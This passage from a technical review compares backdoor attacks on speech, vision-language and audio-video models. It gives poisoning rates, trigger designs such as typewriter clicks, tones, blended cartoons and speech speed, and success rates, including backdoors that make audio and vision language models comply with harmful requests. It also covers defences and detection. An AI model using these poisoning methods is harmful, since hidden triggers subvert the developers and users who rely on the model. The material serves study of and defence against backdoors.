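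Zhai and colleagues proposed a way around this. The attacker uses a clean network to sort the training speakers into 20 groups with similar voices, and poisons 15% of the data in each group with a different quiet tone. Later, the attacker submits all 20 tones in turn. If the customer's voice resembles one of the groups, the system may accept that group's tone.

| Network and dataset | ASR, BadNets (%) | ASR, 20 tones (%) | Error rate, clean (%) | Error rate, BadNets (%) | Error rate, 20 tones (%) |
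|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-vector, TIMIT | 0.0 | 63.5 | 4.3 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| d-vector, VoxCeleb | 99.5 | 52.0 | 12.0 | 21.1 | 13.0 |
| x-vector, TIMIT | 0.0 | 47.3 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| x-vector, VoxCeleb | 2.5 | 45.0 | 11.3 | 19.7 | 15.7 |

The error rate is the average of the rates of accepting the wrong people and rejecting the right ones. BadNets failed in three of the four cases. In the fourth it had an ASR of 99.5%, but the error rate on ordinary speech rose from 12.0% to 21.1%, so the attacker had largely broken the system. The clean networks accepted a trigger for at most 4.0% of customers, so most of the success of the 20 tones comes from the backdoor. But that attack counts as successful if any one of the tones gets through, and a system that locked the account after a few failed attempts would stop many of these successes.

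*A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network* (2023) gives the same reason why ordinary backdoor attacks don't carry over. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025), Fortier, Joshi and colleagues offer a more recent solution, which ties a clicking sound to the training speaker whose voice is most like the victim's. This succeeded up to 90% of the time when the two voices were very similar. With a fixed list of speakers, the attack could target up to 50 people at once and succeeded up to 95.04% of the time.

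The obstacle comes from the task and has little to do with sound. A face-verification system that enrols people after training should resist the basic form of BadNets for the same reason. Comparing an image classifier with a speaker verification system would therefore mix up the effect of modality with the effect of the task.

### Playing the trigger in a room

Only some of the speech studies test triggers played aloud in a room. Such a trigger passes through a loudspeaker and a microphone and mixes with echoes and other sounds on the way, whereas a trigger inserted into an audio file reaches the model unchanged.

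In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas and colleagues installed a backdoored model on an Android phone and played a one-second ultrasonic tone nearby. From home-cinema speakers, the tone activated the backdoor more than 80% of the time at distances of up to one metre, and less often at 1.5 metres. From a laptop, it worked reliably only right next to the phone. In both cases, the tone could make the phone register a command when nobody was speaking, but it was usually too quiet to change the result when somebody spoke one of the other nine words. It did better if that person spoke softly or stood further from the phone.

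*MASTERKEY* (2023) attacked speaker verification with audible triggers played through a loudspeaker and recorded on an iPhone at several short distances. The attack success rate was mostly above 80% across 310 enrolled speakers who weren't in the training data, and it didn't fall noticeably with distance.

Wang and colleagues played recordings with three kinds of trigger in a meeting room and re-recorded them on three phones. On speaker recognition, all three triggers worked every time. On spoken commands, an environmental sound worked every time, a trigger based on a room's echo worked 93.3% of the time, and a tone worked 90% of the time. Each figure is based on only 30 recordings, so the differences amount to at most three recordings and could be due to chance. They also poisoned 20% of the training data, far more than most earlier speech studies did.

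For transcription, *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) reports a test with 204 recordings and a loudspeaker one metre from the microphone. The trigger lasted one second and was about as loud as the speech. It raised the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing or extra words relative to the length of the correct text, to at least 80%, whether it came from the same loudspeaker as the speech or a second one. Feeding the files directly to the model raised the error rate further. However, a high word error rate shows only that the trigger ruined the transcript, which is easier than making the model write a sentence the attacker chose.

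### Transcription and speech language models

A speech language model accepts a recording and a written instruction, and answers in text. Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) attacked one in *Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models*. The model's encoder turns the sound into vectors, a connector converts these into a form the language model can use, and small trainable adapters adjust the language model, whose own parameters stay fixed.

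The trigger was the click of a typewriter key, 220 milliseconds long and as loud as the speech. The researchers poisoned between 5% and 10% of the training data, depending on the task, and trained a separate model for each attack. The backdoored model was meant to label speakers as angry, female or 25 years old, or to replace the transcript with "This is a malicious sentence."

| Task | Dataset | WavLM encoder, ASR (%) | HuBERT (%) | wav2vec 2.0 (%) | Whisper (%) |
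|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | LibriSpeech | 99.20 | 90.76 | 93.85 | 93.40 |
| Emotion | CREMA-D | 99.26 | 99.12 | 98.82 | 99.41 |
| Gender | VoxCeleb2-AE | 94.41 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Age | VoxCeleb2-AE | 94.20 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

A single click was enough for every task except transcription, where even three clicks in a row failed. The attack on transcription worked only when Fortier and colleagues repeated the click throughout the recording. Fixed intervals of one second worked well, but for the results above they used random intervals of 0.75 to 1.5 seconds, which sound more like real typing. A brief sound apparently can't override a whole transcript, which follows the speech from beginning to end, whereas a classifier gives only one answer per recording. The direct counterpart of a small image patch is therefore too weak for transcription,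 but repeated clicks had high success rates, even though only an exact match with the target sentence counted as a success.

*You Are the Trigger* summarises an earlier attack, from 2024, that poisoned the fine-tuning of Whisper, a transcription model, so that environmental sounds made it produce chosen texts of different lengths. Software that detects which parts of a recording contain speech could weaken the attack, because the trigger was unrelated to the speech.

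Fortier and colleagues also tested which of their model's three parts carries the backdoor. In some runs, they took two parts from a clean model, froze them, and trained only the third on poisoned data. In others, they took one part from a fully backdoored model, froze it, and trained the rest on clean data.

| Set-up | ASR, emotion (%) | ASR, transcription (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts trained on poisoned data | 99.26 | 99.20 |
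| Only the encoder trained on poisoned data | 100.0 | 95.88 |
| Only the connector trained on poisoned data | 95.88 | 59.00 |
| Only the adapters trained on poisoned data | 49.56 | 0.00 |
| Backdoored encoder, other parts trained on clean data | 99.85 | 0.00 |
| Backdoored connector, other parts trained on clean data | 19.12 | 0.00 |
| Backdoored adapters, other parts trained on clean data | 17.21 | 0.00 |

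A clean model already labelled 13.78% of the non-angry recordings as angry. The last two results for emotion are close to this baseline, and the 49.56% for the adapters falls to about 41% after correcting for it. Small differences between the other results probably mean little, because accuracy on clean emotional speech varied from 46% to 71% across the set-ups.

The encoder matters most, which is a practical concern because developers often download a ready-made one and build on it. A backdoored encoder passed on the attack almost perfectly in the emotion task, even though the developer's own data was clean, but did not pass it on at all in transcription. This is probably because the encoder can make speech with a click look like angry speech to the clean parts of the model, which then label it as angry. In transcription, the encoder can't produce the malicious sentence this way because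 the clean parts have never learned to write it.

Fine-tuning the encoder can remove the backdoor, but only if it covers enough layers. When Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the last 15 of the 24 layers on clean emotional speech, the attack success rate was still 95.44%. Fine-tuning all 24 layers lowered it to 19.12%.

### Which properties of sound work as triggers

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in the Noise*, compared five kinds of trigger on three audio language models. They trained each model to comply with harmful spoken requests, which it would normally be expected to refuse, when the trigger was present. An attack succeeded if the model gave a harmful answer, so the figures below aren't comparable with those for classifiers. They poisoned 5% of the training portion of a 2,000-item dataset, or at most 100 recordings.

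| Trigger | Qwen2-Audio, ASR (%) | Qwen2.5-Omni, ASR (%) | MiniCPM-o, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of speech | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Emotion | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Background noise | 82.0 | 98.0 | 86.0 |
| Accent | 34.3 | 40.7 | 78.2 |
| Volume | 6.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |

Speed and emotion worked every time as triggers, and background noise usually did. Accent had mixed results and looks weaker still on AdvBench, a separate set of harmful requests. Models with the accent backdoor complied with an average of 53% of AdvBench requests with the trigger, but they refused only about 55% of those without it. If they gave harmful answers to the other 45% or so, the accent made little difference.

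The volume trigger failed on all three models, and poisoning more of the training data didn't help. Lin and colleagues suggest that the audio encoders aren't very sensitive to loudness. The results of Wang and colleagues suggest a more specific explanation, that many audio models cancel any change in volume by rescaling each recording to a standard level before processing it. Image models usually apply the same scaling to the whole dataset, so a brighter picture stays brighter. SCALE-UP, a detection method designed for images, relies on this when it makes inputs stronger and checks whether the prediction stays the same. It did no better than guessing on audio models that rescaled each recording, but it detected the backdoor almost perfectly on a speaker verification model that skipped this step. A volume trigger might therefore work on a model without such rescaling, though Lin and colleagues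 didn't test one.

Defences also affect added sounds and changes to the voice differently. Lin and colleagues used a program that keeps only the parts of a recording that contain speech. The average ASR for background noise fell from 88.7% to 1.3%, while attacks that changed the speed or emotion of the voice still succeeded 83.3% and 76.3% of the time, respectively. The program can cut out sounds outside the speech, but it can't remove a property of the speech itself.

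Wang and colleagues found a related difference between triggers when they reproduced seven audio attacks, which had success rates from 95.8% to 100%. They mixed each triggered recording with other people's speech and checked whether the model still gave the attacker's answer. Tones and environmental sounds usually still worked after mixing, and this unusually stable prediction made them detectable. Triggers based on emotion or room echo often stopped working after mixing, but mild distortion, such as added noise or a change of speed, easily disrupted them while leaving predictions for ordinary speech mostly unchanged. The STEP detector combines the two tests, and on average it ranked a triggered recording as more suspicious than a clean one 97.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

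## Models that accept several kinds of input: triggers compared directly

Nearly every comparison so far between text, images and sound has also changed the model, the dataset and often the number of classes. Testing a single model that accepts two kinds of input removes most of these differences. An attacker can put the trigger in either a picture or the accompanying question while keeping the model, task, poisoning rate and definition of success the same. This is the fairest test available, although it can't ensure that a word and a patch of pixels are equally strong triggers.

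In models that combine pictures with text, text triggers usually worked better than image triggers, often by a wide margin. Results differed for models that combine video with sound.

### How a picture and a question meet in one model

A vision-language model answers written questions about pictures. It has much the same parts as the speech language model that Fortier and colleagues attacked, with a vision encoder E for the picture I and a connector called a projection, P, whose output vectors z are of the same kind as word embeddings:

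z = P(E(I))

The language model receives z and the embeddings of the question, then writes its answer token by token. A trigger word in the question therefore reaches the model almost directly, while a trigger in the picture reaches it only if the encoder and the projection preserve that trigger.

### Text and image triggers in one benchmark

*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a separate benchmark from BackdoorMBTI, tests 12 attacks on two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. The training data contains 20,000 clean examples from three datasets of captions, questions and dialogues about pictures, plus 200 poisoned examples, a poisoning rate of about 1%. In the main experiments, the researchers trained the projection and the language model but kept the vision encoder fixed, which is common practice.

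The attacker tries to make the model do one of five things: refuse to answer, add a fixed phrase to its answer, comply with a harmful request, write "banana" instead of "car", or describe the Mona Lisa instead of the actual picture. Three of the attacks use text triggers, five use image triggers and four use both. The table gives the ASR in percent for six of the attacks at 1% poisoning, with LLaVA first and Qwen second.

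| Trigger | Refuse | Add a phrase | Comply with harmful request | "Banana" for "car" | Describe the Mona Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word (BadNets) | 100.0 / 99.9 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.7 / 100.0 | 73.0 / 77.5 | 98.4 / 99.0 |
| Sentence (AddSent) | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 99.6 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 53.1 / 18.2 | 99.7 / 99.6 |
| Patch (BadNets) | 0.0 / 5.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 32.3 / 37.2 | 17.1 / 19.9 | 0.6 / 3.0 |
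| Faint cartoon (Blend) | 97.3 / 64.3 | 93.5 / 29.9 | 95.4 / 69.0 | 70.2 / 36.3 | 93.8 / 72.2 |
| Faint stripes (SIG) | 0.0 / 14.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 34.6 | 25.1 / 23.4 | 8.6 / 4.5 |
| Word and patch together | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.2 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 99.6 | 77.5 / 38.8 | 98.7 / 98.5 |

The text version of BadNets worked almost every time on four of the five behaviours, while the image version mostly failed. Even on harmful requests, the image patch had little effect on LLaVA, which complied with 32.3% of them with the patch and 26.1% without it. Corrected for chance, the patch's success rate is only about 8%.

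However, the size of text's lead depended heavily on the model and the image trigger. Averaged over the five behaviours, the image trigger Blend had an ASR of 90% on LLaVA, compared with 94% for the trigger word. On Qwen, the figures were 54% and 95%. Blend also beat the inserted sentence on both models at turning cars into bananas, a task that depends more on the content of the picture.

Text's advantage over the image patch also depends on how many training examples are poisoned. With 1,000 poisoned examples (about 5%), the patch made LLaVA refuse 99.0% of the time, add the phrase 98.3% of the time and comply with harmful requests 99.7% of the time. With 200 (about 1%), the rates for refusing and adding the phrase were zero. For these behaviours, text's main advantage was that it needed fewer poisoned examples. The patch was still weaker at making LLaVA describe the Mona Lisa, with an ASR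 of 65.4%. *BackdoorVLM* has no matching results for Qwen at 5%.

The fixed vision encoder explains part of the patch's remaining weakness. In another set of runs at 5%, the patch's ASR for the Mona Lisa was 59.5% with the encoder fixed and 98.4% when the researchers trained the whole model. (The 59.5% and the 65.4% come from nominally identical settings, so differences of a few points between single runs mean little.) Fixing the encoder gives text triggers an advantage because training can adapt the part of the model that processes words but not the part that first processes the picture.

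### Why Blend beats the patch, and which triggers survive a change of style

The patch in *BackdoorVLM* was a 30×30 square of random noise in a random place, while Blend mixed a Hello Kitty cartoon into the whole picture at a strength of 0.2. The paper's explanation is that a model learns a change to a large area more easily. Heat maps for two example pictures fit this, because the vision encoder's attention was concentrated on the patch but more spread out with Blend. This suggests that the model can recognise the cartoon from only part of it.

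This explanation is incomplete, because SIG's stripes also cover the whole picture, yet they failed almost as badly as the patch at 1%. The benchmark attributes that failure to the models' robustness to regular wave patterns like these. Alternatively, the encoder may have learned in its original training to represent cartoon characters better than stripes. Testing different patterns blended at equal strength could separate the effect of a trigger's area from the effect of its content.

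Blend's advantage is even larger when the training pictures differ in style from those the model is given in use. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to redraw training pictures in an Expressionist or a Realist style. They poisoned 5% of the redrawn pictures and trained the captioning model OpenFlamingo on the set. They then tested whether the triggers made the model answer "banana" when added to ordinary photographs from COCO.

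| Image trigger | ASR after training on Expressionist pictures (%) | ASR after training on Realist pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blend | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| Patch optimised for the model (DualKey) | 97.4 | 39.9 |
| Low-frequency pattern | 51.5 | 1.0 |
| Pattern generated for each picture (InputAware) | 32.7 | 7.5 |
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 7.7 | 14.3 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The fixed patch kept a high success rate when up to 90% of the training pictures were redrawn and the rest were ordinary, so it did not fail because it was too weak to learn. Liang and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on redrawn pictures fails to separate the patch from their style. They also tried a yellow oval placed over the parts of the picture that matter most for the correct answer. On OpenFlamingo and a similar model, Otter, the oval kept 77% to 82% of its usual success rate after the change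 of style, compared with 13% to 19% for the patch. On a third model, BLIP-2, the oval kept only 21% to 26%.

For text triggers, the researchers had language models lengthen or shorten the training questions, then tested on the original wording. Triggers made of unusual characters kept working, probably because such characters are rare in any kind of question. A trigger based on writing style was much less reliable, since rewording a question also changes its style. The results for pictures were similar. A fixed, distinctive pattern such as the cartoon kept working, while most triggers that depended on the content of the picture did not.

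The same study shows that a text trigger can be weak in a vision-language model. At 0.5% poisoning, an inserted word of six characters had an attack success rate of only 4.78%. Doubling the word's length raised this to 54.38%, while six characters chosen by an optimisation method called GCG exceeded 99%. On a larger and more varied training set of 350,000 examples, image triggers reached success rates of up to 97% at 0.2% poisoning. That is still 700 poisoned examples, more than three times as many as *BackdoorVLM* used at 1%.

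### What happens when a model learns two triggers together

If an attacker puts a trigger in both the text and the picture of every poisoned example, the model could learn to respond to either trigger or to the combination. *BackdoorVLM* trained models this way and tested each trigger alone. For refusals on LLaVA at 1% poisoning, the trigger word alone worked 100% of the time and the image patch alone 0%. For cars and bananas, the word alone scored 74.2%, the patch alone 0%, and the two together 77.5%.

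The patch also failed at 1% when it was the only trigger, so these figures alone don't prove that the word prevented the model from learning it. Longer training gives better evidence. Over five epochs, models trained with only the patch learned it for behaviours such as refusing. In models trained with both triggers, the word by itself worked nearly every time after one epoch, while the patch's success rate by itself stayed near zero throughout. Once a model can predict the attacker's answer from the word, learning the patch as well improves its predictions little.

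The attacker can change this by adding examples that contain only one of the triggers and have a normal answer. With such examples, Qwen refused 93.6% of the time when given both the word and the patch, and 9.8% of the time when given the word alone. It had evidently learned to detect the patch, which it had mostly failed to do when the patch was the only trigger. The same change had little effect on LLaVA, which refused 81.7% of the time with both triggers and 79.1% with the word alone.

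Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, studied the same problem in InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits a picture according to a written instruction. They trained it to return photographs of faces unchanged unless it received a trigger, in which case it should produce a picture of a cat. They paired each image trigger (a white box, a pair of glasses or a stop sign) with a text trigger such as "mignneko" or "latte coffee".

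They call it backdoor modality collapse when one kind of input controls the backdoor and the triggers in the others have almost no effect. To measure this, they first calculate a score v for each output, which is its similarity to the cat picture minus its similarity to the normal output. With I for the image trigger, T for the text trigger and ∅ for no trigger, the contribution of the image trigger is

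φ_I = ½[v(I) − v(∅)] + ½[v(I,T) − v(T)]

This is a Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. It averages what the image trigger adds when it is alone and what it adds when the text trigger is already there. The formula for text swaps I and T. A separate measure, the interaction, shows whether the two triggers together do more than the sum of their separate effects:

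interaction = v(I,T) − v(I) − v(T) + v(∅)

Suppose the score is −0.5 without a trigger, −0.4 with the image trigger alone, and 0.4 with the text trigger alone or with both. The image trigger contributes ½·0.1 + ½·0 = 0.05 and the text trigger ½·0.9 + ½·0.8 = 0.85. The interaction is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1.

Wang and colleagues measured 18 combinations of trigger pair, poisoning rate and poisoning method. The text trigger contributed between 0.74 and 1.00, and the image trigger between 0.004 and 0.14, or at most about 16% of the total. The image trigger contributed little even when some poisoned examples contained only the image trigger and gave the model a direct training signal for it.

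These image triggers worked reasonably well when the model was trained on them alone, unlike the patch in *BackdoorVLM* at 1%. They succeeded 61% to 78% of the time, compared with 99.6% for each text trigger. Ineffective image triggers are therefore unlikely to explain why text dominated almost completely in joint training.

The interaction was negative in all 18 cases, which Wang and colleagues describe as redundancy or interference. Redundancy fits the numbers better. If the text trigger alone already produces the cat, the image trigger adds nothing, and the arithmetic makes the interaction negative, as in the example above. In most cases, the two measures imply that adding the image trigger to the text trigger barely changed the score, so it didn't weaken the attack.

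The glasses results may even overstate the image backdoor. The glasses alone raised the score by about 0.2 at every poisoning rate from 1% to 10%, whereas a real backdoor would normally get stronger with more poisoned data. The model's ordinary task was to return the face unchanged, so glasses in the input would also appear in the output and make it less similar to the normal output, even without a backdoor.

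### Question answering with older models

Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Multimodal Learning*, found an even larger gap in five older models that answer questions about pictures. The text trigger was the word "Consider" at the start of the question, and the image trigger was a 64×64 blue square in the middle of the picture. Both were meant to make the model answer "wallet". When they poisoned 0.1% of the training data (about 443 of 443,000 examples), the word succeeded at least 99.6% of the time on every model and the square at most 0.5% of the time. At 1% poisoning, the square's success rate was 49.7% on one model and 0% on the other four.

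The paper's written definition counts an attack as successful if the model's answer matches none of the correct ones. Taken literally, this would count every ordinary mistake as a success, so only a model that never made mistakes could have an attack success rate of 0%. Presumably, the answer also had to be "wallet" for an attack to count.

All five models used an object detector, pretrained on other images, that summarised each new image as 36 regions. A plain blue square may have little effect on such a summary. The image trigger may therefore be weak partly because of how the models process images, as with the fixed encoder in *BackdoorVLM*.

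Using both triggers helped slightly when very little of the training data was poisoned. With 0.006% poisoned, or about 27 examples, the ASR on one model was 83.1% with the word alone and 88.2% with both. Han and colleagues raised this to 94.4% by choosing which examples to poison. Their method selects examples that push the model's parameters most strongly toward the backdoor, which it can identify early in training.

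### Video and sound without a written instruction

In all the models above, the text is a question, an instruction or a caption that tells the model what to produce, so a trigger word there may have unusual influence over the output. A sentiment classifier receives only a text to classify, so text's advantage in vision-language models may not extend to the classifiers in BackdoorMBTI or in the experiments of Koffas and colleagues. Models that combine video and sound allow a comparison in which neither input tells the model what to produce.

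Han and colleagues also attacked a model that transcribes speech from an audio recording and a video of the speaker's lips. The sound trigger was a voice saying "Hi, Siri" in the first second, and the video trigger was a 5×5-pixel white square near the mouth. The attacker wanted the word "Consider" to appear in the transcript. The first three columns of success rates show models tested with the trigger or triggers they were trained on.

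| Poisoning rate | Sound trigger (%) | Video trigger (%) | Both (%) | Trained on both, tested with sound trigger (%) | Trained on both, tested with video trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 57.85 | 88.17 | 91.22 | 0 | 73.48 |
| 0.1% | 94.55 | 94.64 | 93.16 | 0.28 | 65.90 |
| 0.2% | 95.38 | 94.36 | 93.90 | 2.50 | 20.70 |
| 0.5% | 94.18 | 95.84 | 95.84 | 6.47 | 0.65 |

The model relies mainly on sound to transcribe speech, but the video trigger was much stronger than the audio trigger at the lowest poisoning rate. Han and colleagues conclude that the input that matters most for the ordinary task is not necessarily the one that most affects the backdoor. The video trigger's advantage also depended on its design, and almost disappeared when they shrank the white square to a single pixel.

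They also conclude that poisoning both inputs can make an attack less effective than poisoning one. At 0.1% and 0.2%, the model with both triggers scored lower than either model with one, but by at most 1.5 points. The scores are averages over ten runs, so the difference may be real, but it would hardly matter to an attacker.

The last two columns show a much larger effect. At 0.5% poisoning, the model trained on both triggers responded to the pair 95.84% of the time but to either trigger alone less than 7% of the time. It had apparently learned the combination as the trigger. In the vision-language models, by contrast, the word alone was usually enough. An attacker who poisons both inputs may therefore be unable to use only one of them later.

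*Look, Listen, and Attack* (Hammoud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested image attacks on models that recognise actions in video. An earlier study had found such attacks weak on video, but it had considered only patch attacks that left the labels unchanged. Hammoud and colleagues changed the labels and poisoned 10% of the training data. With the same trigger in every frame, the attack success rate across three datasets was 98.9% to 99.6% for BadNets and 86.7% to 99.3% for Blend. Varying the trigger from frame to frame, for example by moving the patch, raised the success rate in 11 of 15 combinations of attack and dataset.

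One of the datasets, Kinetics-Sounds, contains actions that people can also recognise by ear, so the researchers could attack video and sound on the same clips with the same classes. The five image attacks had ASRs of 97.5% to 99.9% on the video when the trigger stayed the same in every frame. On the soundtrack, a quiet 800 Hz tone reached 96.4% and a narrow band of high-frequency noise reached 96.0%. The video triggers did slightly better, but the video network had also been pretrained and classified 81% of clean clips correctly, compared with only 49% for the audio network, which was trained from scratch.

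Hammoud and colleagues then joined the networks in two ways. In late fusion, each network makes a prediction and the system combines their scores. In early fusion, a new classifier receives the features from both networks and makes a single prediction.

| Backdoored part | ASR, late fusion (%) | ASR, early fusion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 71.0 to 77.9 | 92.2 to 93.7 |
| Video only (five image attacks) | 67.0 to 75.1 | 98.2 to 99.8 |
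| Both | 99.3 to 100 | 99.8 to 100 |

Late fusion weakens an attack on one input because the clean network's output still favours the right answer. A company that buys a video network from outside could therefore train its own audio network and combine the two networks' outputs as a partial defence.

A second trigger always helped here, which seems to conflict with the results on joint training. The likely reason is that Hammoud and colleagues planted a backdoor in each network separately before joining them, so each network had to learn its own trigger and the stronger one couldn't make the other unnecessary. Competition between triggers may therefore depend more on how the attacker trains the model than on which kinds of input it accepts.

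### Whether a trigger can cross from one input to another

Every trigger in these results also appeared in the training data, so none of them shows a backdoor carrying over to a new trigger in another kind of input. *Under the Skin* (2026) describes an attack that does this, called backdoor infection. Someone plants a backdoor in one kind of input by any existing method. An attacker who knows the trigger then constructs a new one in a different kind of input and activates the backdoor without changing the model. The paper attributes this weakness to models being designed to map text, images and sound into a shared set of vectors. If the new trigger produces vectors close enough to those of the old one, the later parts of the model may process the two in the same way. The paper describes itself as the first known work on this form of transfer.

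Someone who finds a text backdoor in a published model might prefer to activate it through an image, because an added patch is harder to notice than an added word.

However, a trigger that an attacker constructs for this purpose differs from a natural counterpart, such as the spoken form of a written word. A backdoor that responds to the written word "BadMagic" might also respond when somebody says it aloud or holds up a sign with it. This would happen only if the model represents the spoken or pictured word much as it represents the typed one, and the backdoor depends on that shared representation instead of the exact token. The experiments with paired triggers can't settle whether this happens, because they never present the same word in two forms. There is some reason to doubt it, since the voice backdoor that Ye and colleagues planted never responded to genuine recordings of the speaker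 whose voice its trigger imitated.

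## Explanations for the differences and how well each is supported

Yu and colleagues don't explain why attacks succeeded more often on text than on images in BackdoorMBTI. They say only that backdoors are robust, which restates the high success rates without explaining the difference. The first version of their paper called audio "concise", but in discussing how defences coped with noisy recordings, not how often attacks succeeded.

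The experiments suggest several explanations. Text triggers may be easier to learn because clean texts never contain them, or because one word is a large part of a short sentence. The text models may be larger or better prepared. Random cropping may damage image triggers during training, or researchers may have compared faint image patterns with plainly readable words. No published experiment seems to vary one of these factors across modalities while keeping the others the same. The evidence comes from experiments within one modality and from two mathematical theories.

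### Words that clean texts never contain

A very simple model shows why a rare word makes a good trigger. Suppose a classifier has a weight w for each word in its vocabulary and adds up the weights of the words in a review to get a score z. The probability that the review is positive is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This is logistic regression on a "bag of words", meaning that the model ignores word order. When the model trains on a review, the weight of each word in it changes by

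Δw = r·(y − p)

where y is 1 if the label is positive and 0 if it is negative, and r is the learning rate. Words that don't appear in the review keep their old weights.

If the trigger is "cf" and no clean review contains it, only poisoned reviews change its weight. They are all labeled "positive", so every change raises the weight. Adding more clean reviews doesn't lower it.

Suppose the weights of the other words in a negative review add up to −3, which gives p = 0.047, and stay fixed. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first poisoned review raises the weight of "cf" from 0 to 0.5·(1 − 0.047) = 0.48. The second adds 0.46, slightly less because p has risen. After eight poisoned reviews the weight is 3.11, enough to outweigh the other words, so the model classifies the review as positive. After about 50, p reaches 0.95. Predictions for clean reviews stay the same because none of them contains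 "cf".

With a common word, clean data does push back. Suppose the attacker puts "film" in 100 poisoned reviews, and 300 clean negative reviews with the same score of −3 also contain it. The weight settles where the upward and downward changes cancel:

100·(1 − p) = 300·p

This gives p = 0.25, so the model still classifies the triggered reviews as negative and the attack fails. Clean positive reviews that contain "film" have little effect, because the model already classifies them correctly and y − p is close to zero.

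Most results for text fit this account. Rare patterns worked better as triggers than common ones in *BadNL* and *Hidden Killer*, though rare words had only a small advantage in the multilingual experiments of Beniwal and colleagues. Koffas and colleagues used real words such as "trope" and "ruthless" as text triggers. Some clean film reviews probably contain these words, which may have weakened the triggers.

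It's less clear why rarity should favour text over images, since clean photographs almost never have a small checkerboard in the corner either. A word may be easier to learn as a trigger because it has its own entry in the vocabulary, so the model can attach a weight to it immediately. Every pixel has some value in every clean picture, so an image model first has to learn a filter that responds to the whole pattern. If so, text triggers should need fewer poisoned examples than patches. They did in *BackdoorVLM*, but text was the hardest of the three modalities to attack in the 2023 experiments of Koffas and colleagues. One speech result also fits poorly with the rarity explanation. A 21 kHz tone did slightly worse than a spectrogram patch in Yao and colleagues' comparison, even though clean speech commands leave that part of the spectrum empty.

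The argument is also weaker for BERT than for a bag-of-words model. BERT passes all words through the same layers, so training on clean text can change how it processes a trigger that the text doesn't contain. This effect can be large. In Li and colleagues' experiments, clean training at a high learning rate almost erased the BadNets backdoor.

### How averaging weakens a trigger

The bag-of-words model adds up its weights, but some text models average over the words instead. In a text of L words, a trigger word with weight w then adds only w/L to the score. If the text has k trigger words and the other L − k words have an average weight of −3, the score is positive only if

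k·w > 3·(L − k)

| Words in the text | Trigger words | Weight each trigger word needs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | more than 57 |
| 250 | 4 | more than 184.5 |
| 250 | 1 | more than 747 |

The same division applies to the ordinary words, but hundreds of them act together against a single trigger.

Averaging also slows learning. In a text of L words, each poisoned example changes the trigger's weight L times less than in the adding model, and that change then affects the score L times less. Each update therefore moves the score 1/400 as much as in the adding model when the trigger is one word in 20, and 1/62,500 as much when it is one word in 250. Optimisers such as Adam, which BackdoorMBTI uses in its example code, make the slowdown less severe in practice by rescaling the updates for each weight, but the trigger still needs a larger weight.

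In the 2023 results for the simple text model, which averages in this way, the ASR was low and rose roughly in line with the number of trigger words, as the formula's k·w term would suggest. Dai and Chen's LSTM, which doesn't average, was much easier to attack, although they also poisoned more of the data. BERT can also avoid the problem because its attention can give one token much more influence than the rest. Lyu made attacks stronger by concentrating that attention on the trigger.

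Averaging may well explain why text looked so resistant in 2023 and so vulnerable in BackdoorMBTI. If so, the cause is the design of the text model, not text itself. Training an averaging model and BERT on the same poisoned reviews would test this directly.

### The trigger's share of the input

A trigger may also work better when it takes up more of the input, and that share differs greatly between the studies.

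| Trigger | Share of the input (%) |
|---|---|
| One word in a 250-word review | 0.4 |
| 4×4 patch in a 32×32 picture | 1.6 |
| Four words in a 250-word review | 1.6 |
| 20-millisecond tone in a one-second recording | 2 |
| One word in a 20-word sentence | 5 |
| 80-millisecond tone in a one-second recording | 8 |

SST-2, the text dataset in BackdoorMBTI, consists of single sentences. In the 13-word sentence about a film that "rips off many of its ideas", an inserted "cf" is one word in 14, or about 7% of the text. In a 250-word review, it would be about 0.4%. This could help explain why text came first in BackdoorMBTI and last in the 2023 experiments, although the two studies also used different models and very different poisoning rates.

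But triggers that take up the same share of the input don't always succeed equally often. In the 2023 experiments, a 4×4 square succeeded far more often than four words that took up the same share of a review did against the simple text model. Gu and colleagues' single bright pixel covered about 0.13% of a handwritten-digit image and almost never failed, while the faint stripes in *BackdoorVLM* covered the entire picture and mostly failed.

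The share also depends on how the audio is represented. An 80-millisecond tone takes up 8% of a one-second recording. In a spectrogram with 40 frequency bands, a tone that stays within one band would fill only 0.2% of the cells. MFCCs combine all the bands in each slice of time, so the same tone could affect every number in 8% of the slices. A louder tone or a brighter patch has the same share as a weaker one, so none of these percentages measures the trigger's strength.

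### Distance from the clean data

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) offers a measure that includes strength. It treats each input as a list of numbers X and the trigger as a fixed list η that the attacker adds to it. For each training example, the attacker changes the input to X + η and the label to the target label with probability ρ, the poisoning rate. The paper defines an attack as successful if the poisoned model's errors on clean and triggered inputs are both of the same order as a clean model's errors on clean inputs.

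They prove an upper limit on the error for triggered inputs:

error ≤ R/ρ + C·(h/ρ)^α

R is the model's error on the poisoned mixture of data, and C and α depend on how one measures error. The important quantity is h, the probability that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured in the trigger's direction. More training data usually reduces R but doesn't change h.

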